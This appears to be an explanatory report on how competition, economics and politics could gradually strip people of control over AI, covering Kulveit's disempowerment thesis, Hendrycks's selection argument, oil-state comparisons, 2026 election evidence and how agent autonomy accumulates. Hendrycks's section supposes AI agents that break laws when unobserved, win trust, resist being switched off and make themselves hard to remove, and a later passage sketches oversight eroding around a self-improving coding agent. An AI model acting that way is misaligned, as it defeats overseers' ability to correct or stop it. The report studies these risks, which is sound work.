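$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

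For example, suppose that a worker costs 100 and an AI system doing the same work costs 30, so *s* is 70. The laid-off worker finds other income worth 30 and would have spent half of the missing 70 on the industry's products, so *ℓ* is 35. Let *k* be 100. Ten competing firms each automate 66.5 percent of their tasks, although each would make more profit if all ten stopped at 35 percent. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss of sales. More competition and better AI both increase the excess automation.

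Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test several remedies in the model, including retraining, a universal basic income, taxes on profits and voluntary agreements. None of these removes the excess, but a tax on each automated task does if it equals the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, which is 31.5 in this example. The tax has the same effect as the fine on the insurers.

The trap depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they quickly found jobs that paid as well, *ℓ* would be zero and there would be no excess. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, but the excess remains when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption. The model covers only income and profits, so it doesn't show that people would lose control of anything. It does show that firms may bring about a bad outcome even when they foresee it perfectly.

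### Why the economy serves people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that people would lose much more than their wages if AI replaced them at work. In their view, the economy serves people fairly well without anybody planning it to. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee at any time because farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas each do their part, mostly out of self-interest. Those people work because customers will pay, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour.

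Institutions serve people because they need them, which Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment. People also steer the economy deliberately, by striking, boycotting companies, choosing ethical products or refusing to work in certain industries, but these methods depend on the same need. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company that relies on the boycotters' money. If AI did the work and most of the spending came from elsewhere, people could still strike and boycott, but neither would achieve much.

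Earlier technologies took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could do nearly all the thinking in existing jobs and in the new ones that people would otherwise move into. They describe four incentives that would drive firms to adopt AI.

One reason companies might give up control is the competitive pressure that the two insurers face. As AI gets better at decisions such as choosing investments and suppliers, this pressure would spread to those decisions too.

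Another is the ease of copying AI systems, which gives investors a reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Gaps in regulation also favour AI, because employers must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. For example, an employee who costs a firm 100 may take home only 70 after taxes and contributions, and be willing to work for that amount. The firm would still save money by using an AI system that does the job for 85. Firms may therefore replace people even where AI is the less efficient choice for society.

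Finally, Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which students avoid skills that they expect AI to take over and firms stop training people in them. A few years later, skilled people are scarce, so firms turn to AI. This could happen even if AI turns out less capable than expected.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment is one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In it, people stay well off or even become richer, living on investments, government payments or a basic income, and GDP grows quickly. But wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and an increasing part of production goes towards AI, such as ever larger computing facilities. People can no longer direct most of the world's resources to purposes they choose.

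In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop making some goods for people because other customers paid better, and the supply chains for those goods would decay. Entertainment could still be extremely cheap because AI could do the mental work at little cost, while food and housing became hard to afford.

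Most of the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues fear lies in absolute disempowerment, but people lose control during relative disempowerment. People who lost their influence while still comfortable might be unable to stop their comfort from disappearing later, and they might not have tried to prevent this earlier because they were comfortable.

The weakest part of this account is the claim that production would come to serve AI. Businesses sell to one another, but each chain of sales normally ends with a person who wants something. If AI systems neither own nor want anything, human owners are still at the end of the chain. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Differences in growth could also produce this result even if no AI system owned itself. If two companies earn 20 percent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other pays half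 of its profits to its owners, the first is about 14 times as large after thirty years. An economy could therefore fill up with companies that exist mainly to grow, although their owners could change that policy as long as they still had the power to.

### Dependence on speed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a related process called erosion of control. Managers first let AI write emails and handle administration, then run projects, departments and eventually supply chains too large for any person to oversee. Business speeds up until only AI can keep up, so each step creates the need for the next. Attempts to maintain oversight only confirm that people are too slow. The same happens in armed forces, because an army without AI would be outmatched. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people would also lose the skills needed to take over again, and that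 switching the systems off would become prohibitively costly.

This is close to the argument in Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which companies lose their reason to serve people. In erosion of control, people instead lose the ability to run companies, even those whose owners care only about human welfare. The remedies also differ. A generous income for everyone would preserve some of people's influence as customers, but it wouldn't help a manager understand a supply chain that changes a thousand times an hour. Training human operators would help with that, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to need the rest of the population.

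### The argument from natural selection

Competition selects among AI systems as well as among firms. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that evolution can happen without genes or biology. It requires three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers drop the systems that perform badly.

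Hendrycks then considers which variants would spread. Suppose that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options and will sometimes earn more. If it spreads 20 percent faster per month, it can grow from 1 percent of all agents to half in about 25 months. Agents that seem useful, gain people's trust, resist being switched off or make themselves hard to remove would spread for similar reasons. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, which, as with a parasite, requires no intent.

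In Hendrycks's story, companies check their AI carefully at first, then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" after months or years without needing to correct it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds a less obvious kind of selfish trait. An AI system that helps people build more capable but less understandable successors also reduces human control. None of this requires a single dominant system. Hendrycks expects many AI systems, because different users want different things, and his argument depends on that variety.

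Selection doesn't always produce selfishness. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals that suited them, and customers similarly want AI that does what they ask. Hendrycks replies that customers select for what looks useful, and that appearing useful can be easier than being useful. The experiment in which human ratings made AI more convincing but no more accurate shows that this is a real problem. But only a few companies train the most capable models, and they test them before release, which gives them a lot of control over which traits are selected. Hendrycks's argument is a good reason to expect some pressure toward selfish AI, but nobody has measured how strong that pressure is compared with developers' own choices.

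Hendrycks accepts that people could counter natural selection among AI systems, for instance through regulation or by designing the systems' goals carefully, and that global cooperation could weaken the competition that drives it. But he thinks careful design by one developer isn't enough, because less careful developers would gain customers.

### How far the economy has moved

If the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, the share of income that goes to workers should eventually fall. Kulveit and colleagues call that share remarkably stable, but many economists would disagree. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which is about how wages can rise while labour's share falls, draws on a large literature about the decline, including a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that found labour's share had fallen in most countries since the early 1980s. Generative AI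 can't have started a decline that began decades before ChatGPT. Other causes, such as the growth of a few very large companies that need relatively few workers, could already be lowering labour's share, and it would be hard to separate AI's contribution from theirs.

The clearest sign of change is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable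 gap, and firms seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing them.

The gap is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it mostly as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that young workers have lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that depend on practice. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

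Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about what caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Part of it began before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They also find no sign of widespread job losses.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describe AI's effects on jobs as small and somewhat mixed, and report that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They expect most of the transition to AI to come later.

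Productivity matters to the argument because competition can force firms to hand over control only if doing so makes them more efficient. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, sees some signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". He estimates that the construction of data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Furman also thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, while most haven't yet used it on a large scale, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a Chinese news report.

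Not every company seems to need to automate to survive. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary, and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Most have not done so yet. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told a Chinese reporter that technology companies that blame AI for layoffs are mostly correcting for having hired too many people during the pandemic.

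But small effects so far are weak evidence of what comes next. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages rise for years as AI makes people more productive, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Rising wages today would fit this model and a future in which people stay in demand equally well. A better test is whether people find new kinds of paid work as AI takes over existing kinds, and whether labour's share of income holds up where AI use is heaviest.

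The data on young workers bear on control more directly than the totals do, because people usually learn to judge others' work by first doing routine work themselves. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "missing junior loop", in which firms that stop hiring beginners later run out of experts able to check AI. Experienced workers add to the problem when they write down what they know to train AI, which helps to replace them. If a firm saves money by hiring no junior accountants this year, it might have to trust its AI in 2040 because nobody there can check the accounts. But one country's hiring figures over three and a half years can't show whether this will happen, and AI may also help beginners learn faster.

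### Will people still be needed?

Many economists doubt the premise that AI will leave people with little to do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown that past automation also created new tasks for people, which tended to restore demand for labour. Mihov gives the example of radiologists. People predicted that AI that reads scans would make them useless, but hospitals now want more of them because AI helps them handle many more scans. People may also keep paying for work because a human does it, as they do with live music. Catalini and colleagues expect work that depends on status and personal connection to survive.

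Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that even if new jobs eventually appear, the damage happens while displaced workers are waiting for them. Another reply is that new tasks restore the demand for labour only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI. If an AI system can do a job for 5 dollars an hour, no employer will pay a person much more for identical work, however many such jobs there are. This reply doesn't apply to musicians and therapists, because their customers want a person, which suggests that people will keep some jobs. It is less clear whether those jobs would give people much influence over the rest of the economy, which can manage without live music but can't yet manage without electricians.

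### Aren't the owners people?

Many economists would first object that somebody owns the AI. If wages fell to nothing, the income would go to human shareholders, who would spend it as they wished and could dismiss any manager, human or AI, who ignored them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for AI-run companies, similarly argues that a human owner has no reason to let the company's assets serve an AI's own goals.

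Ownership is a safeguard, but it protects only owners, and the richest tenth of American households hold well over four-fifths of the shares that households own. If shares became the main source of income and influence, most people would lose most of their economic power even though humans kept control. This concentration of power among a few people would be a serious problem, but Kulveit and colleagues distinguish it from a loss of power to AI.

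To control a company, its owners also have to understand it. Shareholders already leave most decisions to directors, who leave most of them to managers. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that directors remain essential only as long as people can at least compete with machines at some tasks, including monitoring. As machines improve, it concludes, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". An owner could then still dismiss the AI that runs the company, but would be choosing between AI managers on the basis of reports written by other AI systems. A rival whose owners interfered less might also be more profitable, so shareholders would face the same dilemma as the two insurers.

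That conclusion seems too confident, because a simple, reliable measure can be enough to control a complicated business. Shareholders don't need to understand a chip factory to notice that it has stopped paying dividends. But, as Christiano described, a system that improves whatever people measure may improve the measure without delivering what they wanted. Ownership therefore gives people control over what they can check for themselves, such as cash in the bank, and much less control over side effects that don't appear in the accounts.

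People also have property rights, unlike the horses that cars replaced. Someone with a house and a pension doesn't need an employer, and no AI system can legally take either away. This makes the worst outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment* less likely, but many people own very little, and property rights don't guarantee what people's assets will buy. Suppose that a retired couple have 40,000 dollars a year and spend 15,000 on housing, food and energy. If AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy until those things cost 45,000, the couple can't afford to live, although nobody has violated their property rights.

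So far this effect is mild. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and some other goods enough to increase American inflation. A growing economy can also build more power stations and make more chips, though it can't make more land. Governments could prevent the worst outcomes by taxing AI businesses and supporting people who own little. Property rights also last only as long as governments are willing to enforce them.

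## Would governments, law and public opinion stop the drift?

A government could impose the fine that makes both insurers keep their reviewers. Governments already make carmakers fit seat belts and factories clean their waste water, although a firm that did either when its rivals did not might lose customers to their cheaper products. If a government is slow to act, voters can replace it. Anyone who argues that competition will lead people to lose control therefore has to explain why governments would let that happen.

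Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states, like firms, serve people largely because they need them, and that AI could reduce the need for people in both over the same years. People would then be asking for help from a government that also needed them less.

### Why governments need citizens

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Even tax collection works only because most people pay without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants a skilled workforce has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to give its soldiers political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments, and became democracies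 about two generations later.

Autocrats need people too, because somebody has to staff the police and the army. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government could use AI-controlled armed drones instead of soldiers, who may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives. It could also use AI surveillance to find the organisers of a protest before it began. People would then lose the threat of revolt, their last resort against a government.

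People could lose control of the law more quietly. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, have them write the text, and rely on them to explain existing law. Statutes could become so long and complex that nobody could understand them without an AI system's help. Elections would continue, but elected politicians would make fewer and fewer of the decisions.

Governments would have their own reasons to make these changes, since AI officials would be cheap and consistent, and wouldn't take bribes or build up a personal following. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens might at first get lower crime and better public services. In the worst case they describe, the state comes to treat human judgement as a source of error or a security risk, and keeps people out of all its decisions.

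Pensioners are a difficulty for this account. They do little paid work and no military service, and many receive far more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and his co-authors could fairly reply that the government still needs the pensioners' children, and that no country has yet held elections while its government needed hardly anyone. But then their claim depends on a situation that nobody has observed. The closest real comparison is with countries whose governments get most of their revenue from oil.

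### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from something like oil rather than from taxing its people. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would likewise lose its incentive to look after citizens. It proposes that governments tax the use of AI early, while they still have a reason to.

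The same paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are well-off by world standards and spend heavily on public services and government jobs. But their citizens cannot vote the government out. The comparison therefore fits relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, much better than it fits destitution.

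Researchers have long disputed whether oil hinders democracy. Oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but something else in their history could explain that. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold democracy back.

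Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data by period. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced "resource curse" from about 1980. They attribute this to the governments of developing countries gaining control of oil profits only in the 1970s. Before then, most of the money went to foreign companies, so it couldn't make those governments independent of anyone.

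The most persuasive evidence comes from countries whose oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 of them. Ten years after production peaked, 33 had become more democratic. After fifteen years their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. We would expect this if governments become more accountable when they need taxpayers again. It also suggests that the damage can be reversed, though governments can't stop an oil field from running dry, and income from AI wouldn't run out.

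O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, but it varied a lot between regions and political systems.

The political effect of oil wealth seems to depend largely on the regime a country had before the money arrived. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that the level of democracy in countries that made large discoveries was on average 8 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. But India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Norway, a democracy for generations before it struck oil in 1969, is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not weaken. Brooks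 and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, report the view that resource wealth stabilises whatever regime is already in place, which would explain this pattern.

If AI income worked like oil income, it would mostly help autocrats stay in power, and long-established democracies would have less to fear. That conclusion is weaker than the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the record of oil states could understate the danger. Oil frees a government only from the need for taxes. Saudi Arabia still needs Saudi policemen, soldiers and clerks, and AI might remove that need too.

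However, a government can become independent of its taxpayers only if it collects the income from AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union. In the model, output rises by 12 percent, but income moves from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. If the public uses more of a service when it becomes cheaper to provide, further automation of public services worsens the budget in all but two member states. If foreign investors own the new capital, even more of the income escapes tax.

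A European government in that position would resemble an oil producer of the 1950s whose profits went abroad. It would be short of money and would have good reason to tax AI companies or slow them down. The rentier comparison is more worrying for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and for China.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Voters can direct a state only as well as they understand what is happening to them, which is why *Gradual Disempowerment* treats culture alongside the economy and the state. It draws on research in biology and anthropology into how ideas, habits and beliefs compete and spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. This roughly limited how harmful an idea could be, because a community that lived by a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea died out with it. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that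 forbade its members to have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful today.

AI systems can already write, recommend and pass on ideas, and they may increasingly do so among themselves, so an idea that was bad for people could survive without people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster, because AI can try out many versions of a story or a slogan and keep the most gripping. Societies took decades to learn to cope with junk email and online radicalisation, and they would have less time to adapt to these faster changes.

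Kulveit and his co-authors give one real example, Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Developers now usually train their products not to do this, and Kulveit and his co-authors concede that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that AI systems can pass on behaviour that nobody designed, but also that a few companies could largely suppress it once they chose to.

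The milder outcome they describe is easier to believe. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human music, journalism and argument could flourish in the same way while AI systems produced most of what people read and chose what they saw. People would still have opinions, but they would find it harder to form a shared one without going through an AI system.

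### Repairs that shift the burden

The state sometimes corrects the economy, and public opinion sometimes corrects the state. But harm can also spread from one of these systems to another, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another often just moves the problem.

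The clearest case is a basic income. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone enough to live on. The payments would protect people from the loss of their wages, but people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. A government that wanted to silence its critics could threaten to stop their payments.

The other remedies have similar drawbacks. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they may read. If voters get more direct power over the state, whoever can sway voters also gains power over the state.

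A payment that the law guarantees to everybody is harder to use as a threat than one that officials hand out case by case. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But he lost a lot of support over the decision and dropped his campaign for re-election in 2018. Voters could punish him because they lived in a working democracy and the payment was only a small part of their income. People who lived entirely on such a payment would be in a weaker position, though it could still leave them better off than no income at all.

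### Jedlička's critique: where is the resistance?

The scenarios so far describe only how things could get worse. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks this is their main fault. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis for counting only reinforcing feedback, which speeds a process up, as when a company spends its AI profits on lobbying for looser AI rules. They leave out dampening feedback, which slows a process down, as when layoffs anger voters, who then elect politicians who restrict layoffs. Without dampening feedback, society seems to slide towards catastrophe without anyone responding.

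Dampening feedback arises because people act on what they believe is happening. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, Jedlička argues, the public's reaction to layoffs will depend more on what people blame for them than on what caused them. Companies that blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway may therefore provoke real resistance to AI. If a warning alarms enough people, they may also prevent the outcome it warned of.

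People threatened by a technology organise against it. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. His recent examples include the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, hunger strikes outside AI companies, and attempts to sabotage models by planting bad data. Unlike most earlier victims of automation, many of the people now at risk are highly educated professionals, who may be better at organising.

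Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" facing a movement of people who have lost their work or their independence. The loyalists would be investors, employees and suppliers of AI companies, and everyone else who has come to depend on those companies. Attachment to AI companions might bring recruits to the loyalists. The movement might gain from what psychologists call reactance, people's urge to win back a freedom they feel is being taken away. He thinks open and possibly violent conflict between the two sides is more plausible than a smooth decline.

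He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections and strict AI laws, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary rules. These differences may last, because early choices tend to be hard to reverse, as they were with the width of railway tracks. This counts against the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

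Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI. He argues that the expectation alone of a technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI improves beyond human control, could set off this social upheaval first and delay or prevent the technological one.

Jedlička concedes that his framework doesn't predict which way events will go. Governments might crush a revolt and so entrench the existing order for decades, or events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before anything interrupted them. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having escaped earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape one set by machines cleverer than themselves.

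The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Over the following century, workers did win factory laws, legal trade unions and the vote. It surely helped that the factories couldn't run without them. Implicit alignment is therefore part of the reason past resistance worked, and Jedlička's examples can't show that resistance would still work without it.

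A small model shows how both sides could be right. Let *L* be the share of their influence that people have lost, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the pressure to automate takes away another 3 percentage points a year. People's motive to resist grows with what they have lost, but their means of resisting shrink with it, so let resistance be proportional to *L* and also to the influence they have left, 1 − *L*:

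$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 0.03 - 0.16\,L(1-L)$$

The drift stops when people have lost a quarter of their influence, because resistance then equals the pressure (0.16 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.03). If a shock pushed the loss up to 60 percent, resistance would bring it back down to a quarter. If the loss passed 75 percent, people would be too weak to reverse it and would go on to lose all their influence. If the pressure rose to 5 points a year, the drift would never stop, because resistance can't exceed 4 points.

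The numbers are invented, but the pattern is useful. Jedlička is right that a model without the second term gives the wrong answer at the start, when people are still powerful, though there may be a point, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, after which that term is no longer enough to protect people. Their paper also gives a reason to expect weak resistance even early on, since companies growing rich from AI will spend some of the money on shaping policy and opinion.

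Others doubt that democracy restrains powerful companies even now. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that free elections coexist with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that the people with the most political influence often don't pay their share of tax. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) suggests that organised movements could help. Its example is the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people who might commit benefit fraud. Campaigners took the state to court, and in 2020 the judges stopped the system because it violated the right to privacy. But the paper warns that governments often resist such campaigns, and this one depended on human judges.

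### American voters in November 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of how strong the resistance is. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tougher rules for big technology companies, found that Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements mentioning those companies from 2020 to 2024. In 2026 it counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on the subject (*The AI Election*, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with hard-line positions on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

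So far, the AI industry's money has won it less political power than *Gradual Disempowerment* might lead one to expect. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI campaign groups backed lost. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million, while groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

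It is harder to say how many votes AI decided. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local contests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published had pro-AI records. But Republicans in Congress are generally much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and Republicans lost everywhere, so this count can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of party.

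Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were answering a single question. Of 41 measures on data centres in ten states, 40 went against the industry. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. This is a large example of the dampening feedback that Jedlička describes.

Still, people can vote against a data centre for reasons unrelated to handing decisions to AI. Seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their own community, according to a Gallup survey that Newsweek cites, and their reasons include electricity bills and a suspicion that politicians do favours for rich companies. Fewer data centres would mean fewer copies of AI systems, which might slow every route to loss of control. But a ban in Ohio doesn't make an insurer keep its human reviewers, and companies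 can build elsewhere.

Congress could pass laws that do address delegation, and Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. But the winners have little consensus on what it should say, and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the pressure to divide the party. They also report an estimate by METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic has doubled in a year, largely because AI is speeding up the company's own work. Lawmaking rarely speeds up that much, so new laws may lag behind the technology.

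### Voluntary promises and rival states

The White House can act faster than Congress if it settles for agreements instead of laws. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release, let outsiders test them too, and share information about the risks.

Outside tests and shared information could help by letting each company see whether the others are keeping their promises, as the repeated version of the insurers' game requires. But a voluntary agreement has no equivalent of the fine, and each company would still gain by doing less than it promised. The promises also came only from companies that build AI, not from the insurers, banks and hospitals that might stop checking its decisions.

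A government that wants to regulate AI still has to compete with other countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least control. If a cautious country grew by 2 percent a year and a rival that automated everything grew by 6, the rival's economy would more than double in size relative to the cautious country's after twenty years, and the rival could spend correspondingly more on weapons. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries adopt them together.

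American opponents of regulation already use this argument. According to Gage, the campaign network funded by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz holds that regulation helps China. But China's Communist Party doesn't want to lose control of AI either, which weakens the argument. Jedlička expects the party's power over companies to let it keep AI systems obedient. That would protect the party's control, but Chinese citizens could still lose what leverage they have as the state grew stronger.

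Governments are in the same position as the insurers, except that no higher authority can fine them. They have sometimes cooperated without one, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Each side could count the other's missile silos from space. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but they can't show whether officials still read AI systems' recommendations before signing them.

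## How much autonomy do AI systems already have, and how does it build up?

An official can sign an AI system's recommendation without reading it, and the official's superiors may never notice. Organisations usually hand over control in this way through a series of smaller decisions, each made for a good reason, rather than through a single deliberate choice.

In January, a hypothetical company's coding agent fixes small errors, and an engineer approves every change. In March, the head of the software team, pleased with its work, gives it tasks that last all afternoon. In May, the security department gives it access to the live customer database because it keeps having to ask for extracts. In July, the engineers can't read every change, so they read only those that another AI system flags. In September, the team asks the agent to help build its next version. Several people have approved individual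 steps, but none of them has approved the combined result, an AI system that works on live data, mostly without people reading its changes, and helps build its own successor.

The steps multiply rather than add. Let *n* be the number of agents, *a* the number of actions each takes in a day, *d* the share of those actions that could do serious damage, and *r* the share that a person reads. The number of potentially damaging actions that nobody reads is then

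$$U = n \times a \times d \times (1-r)$$

Suppose the company starts with one agent that takes 200 actions a day, that 1 percent of these could do damage, and that people read 90 percent of all actions. *U* is then 0.2 a day, or one unread, potentially damaging action every five days. Now four managers each change one thing. The agent takes 600 actions a day, 3 percent of them could do damage, people read 70 percent, and the company runs three agents. Each change triples one factor (the unread share rises from 10 to 30 percent), so *U* is now about 16 a day, 81 times as many.

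An action that nobody reads may still be correct. If the agents' rate of harmful mistakes also fell 81-fold, the company would be no worse off. But someone has to measure that rate, and the company now has fewer people reading the agents' work.

### How much agents do alone

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is already far out of date. By September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two standards differ, since a system can finish a task of several days without doing so reliably, but the trend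 is clearly toward longer tasks.

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents complete delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the figures from the company's November update. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

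Some of that rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. For example, agents might succeed at 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If easy tasks went from 26 to 72 percent of what researchers delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. This matters a lot for measuring how capable the agents are, but less for autonomy, because either way they complete twice the share of delegated tasks without anyone intervening.

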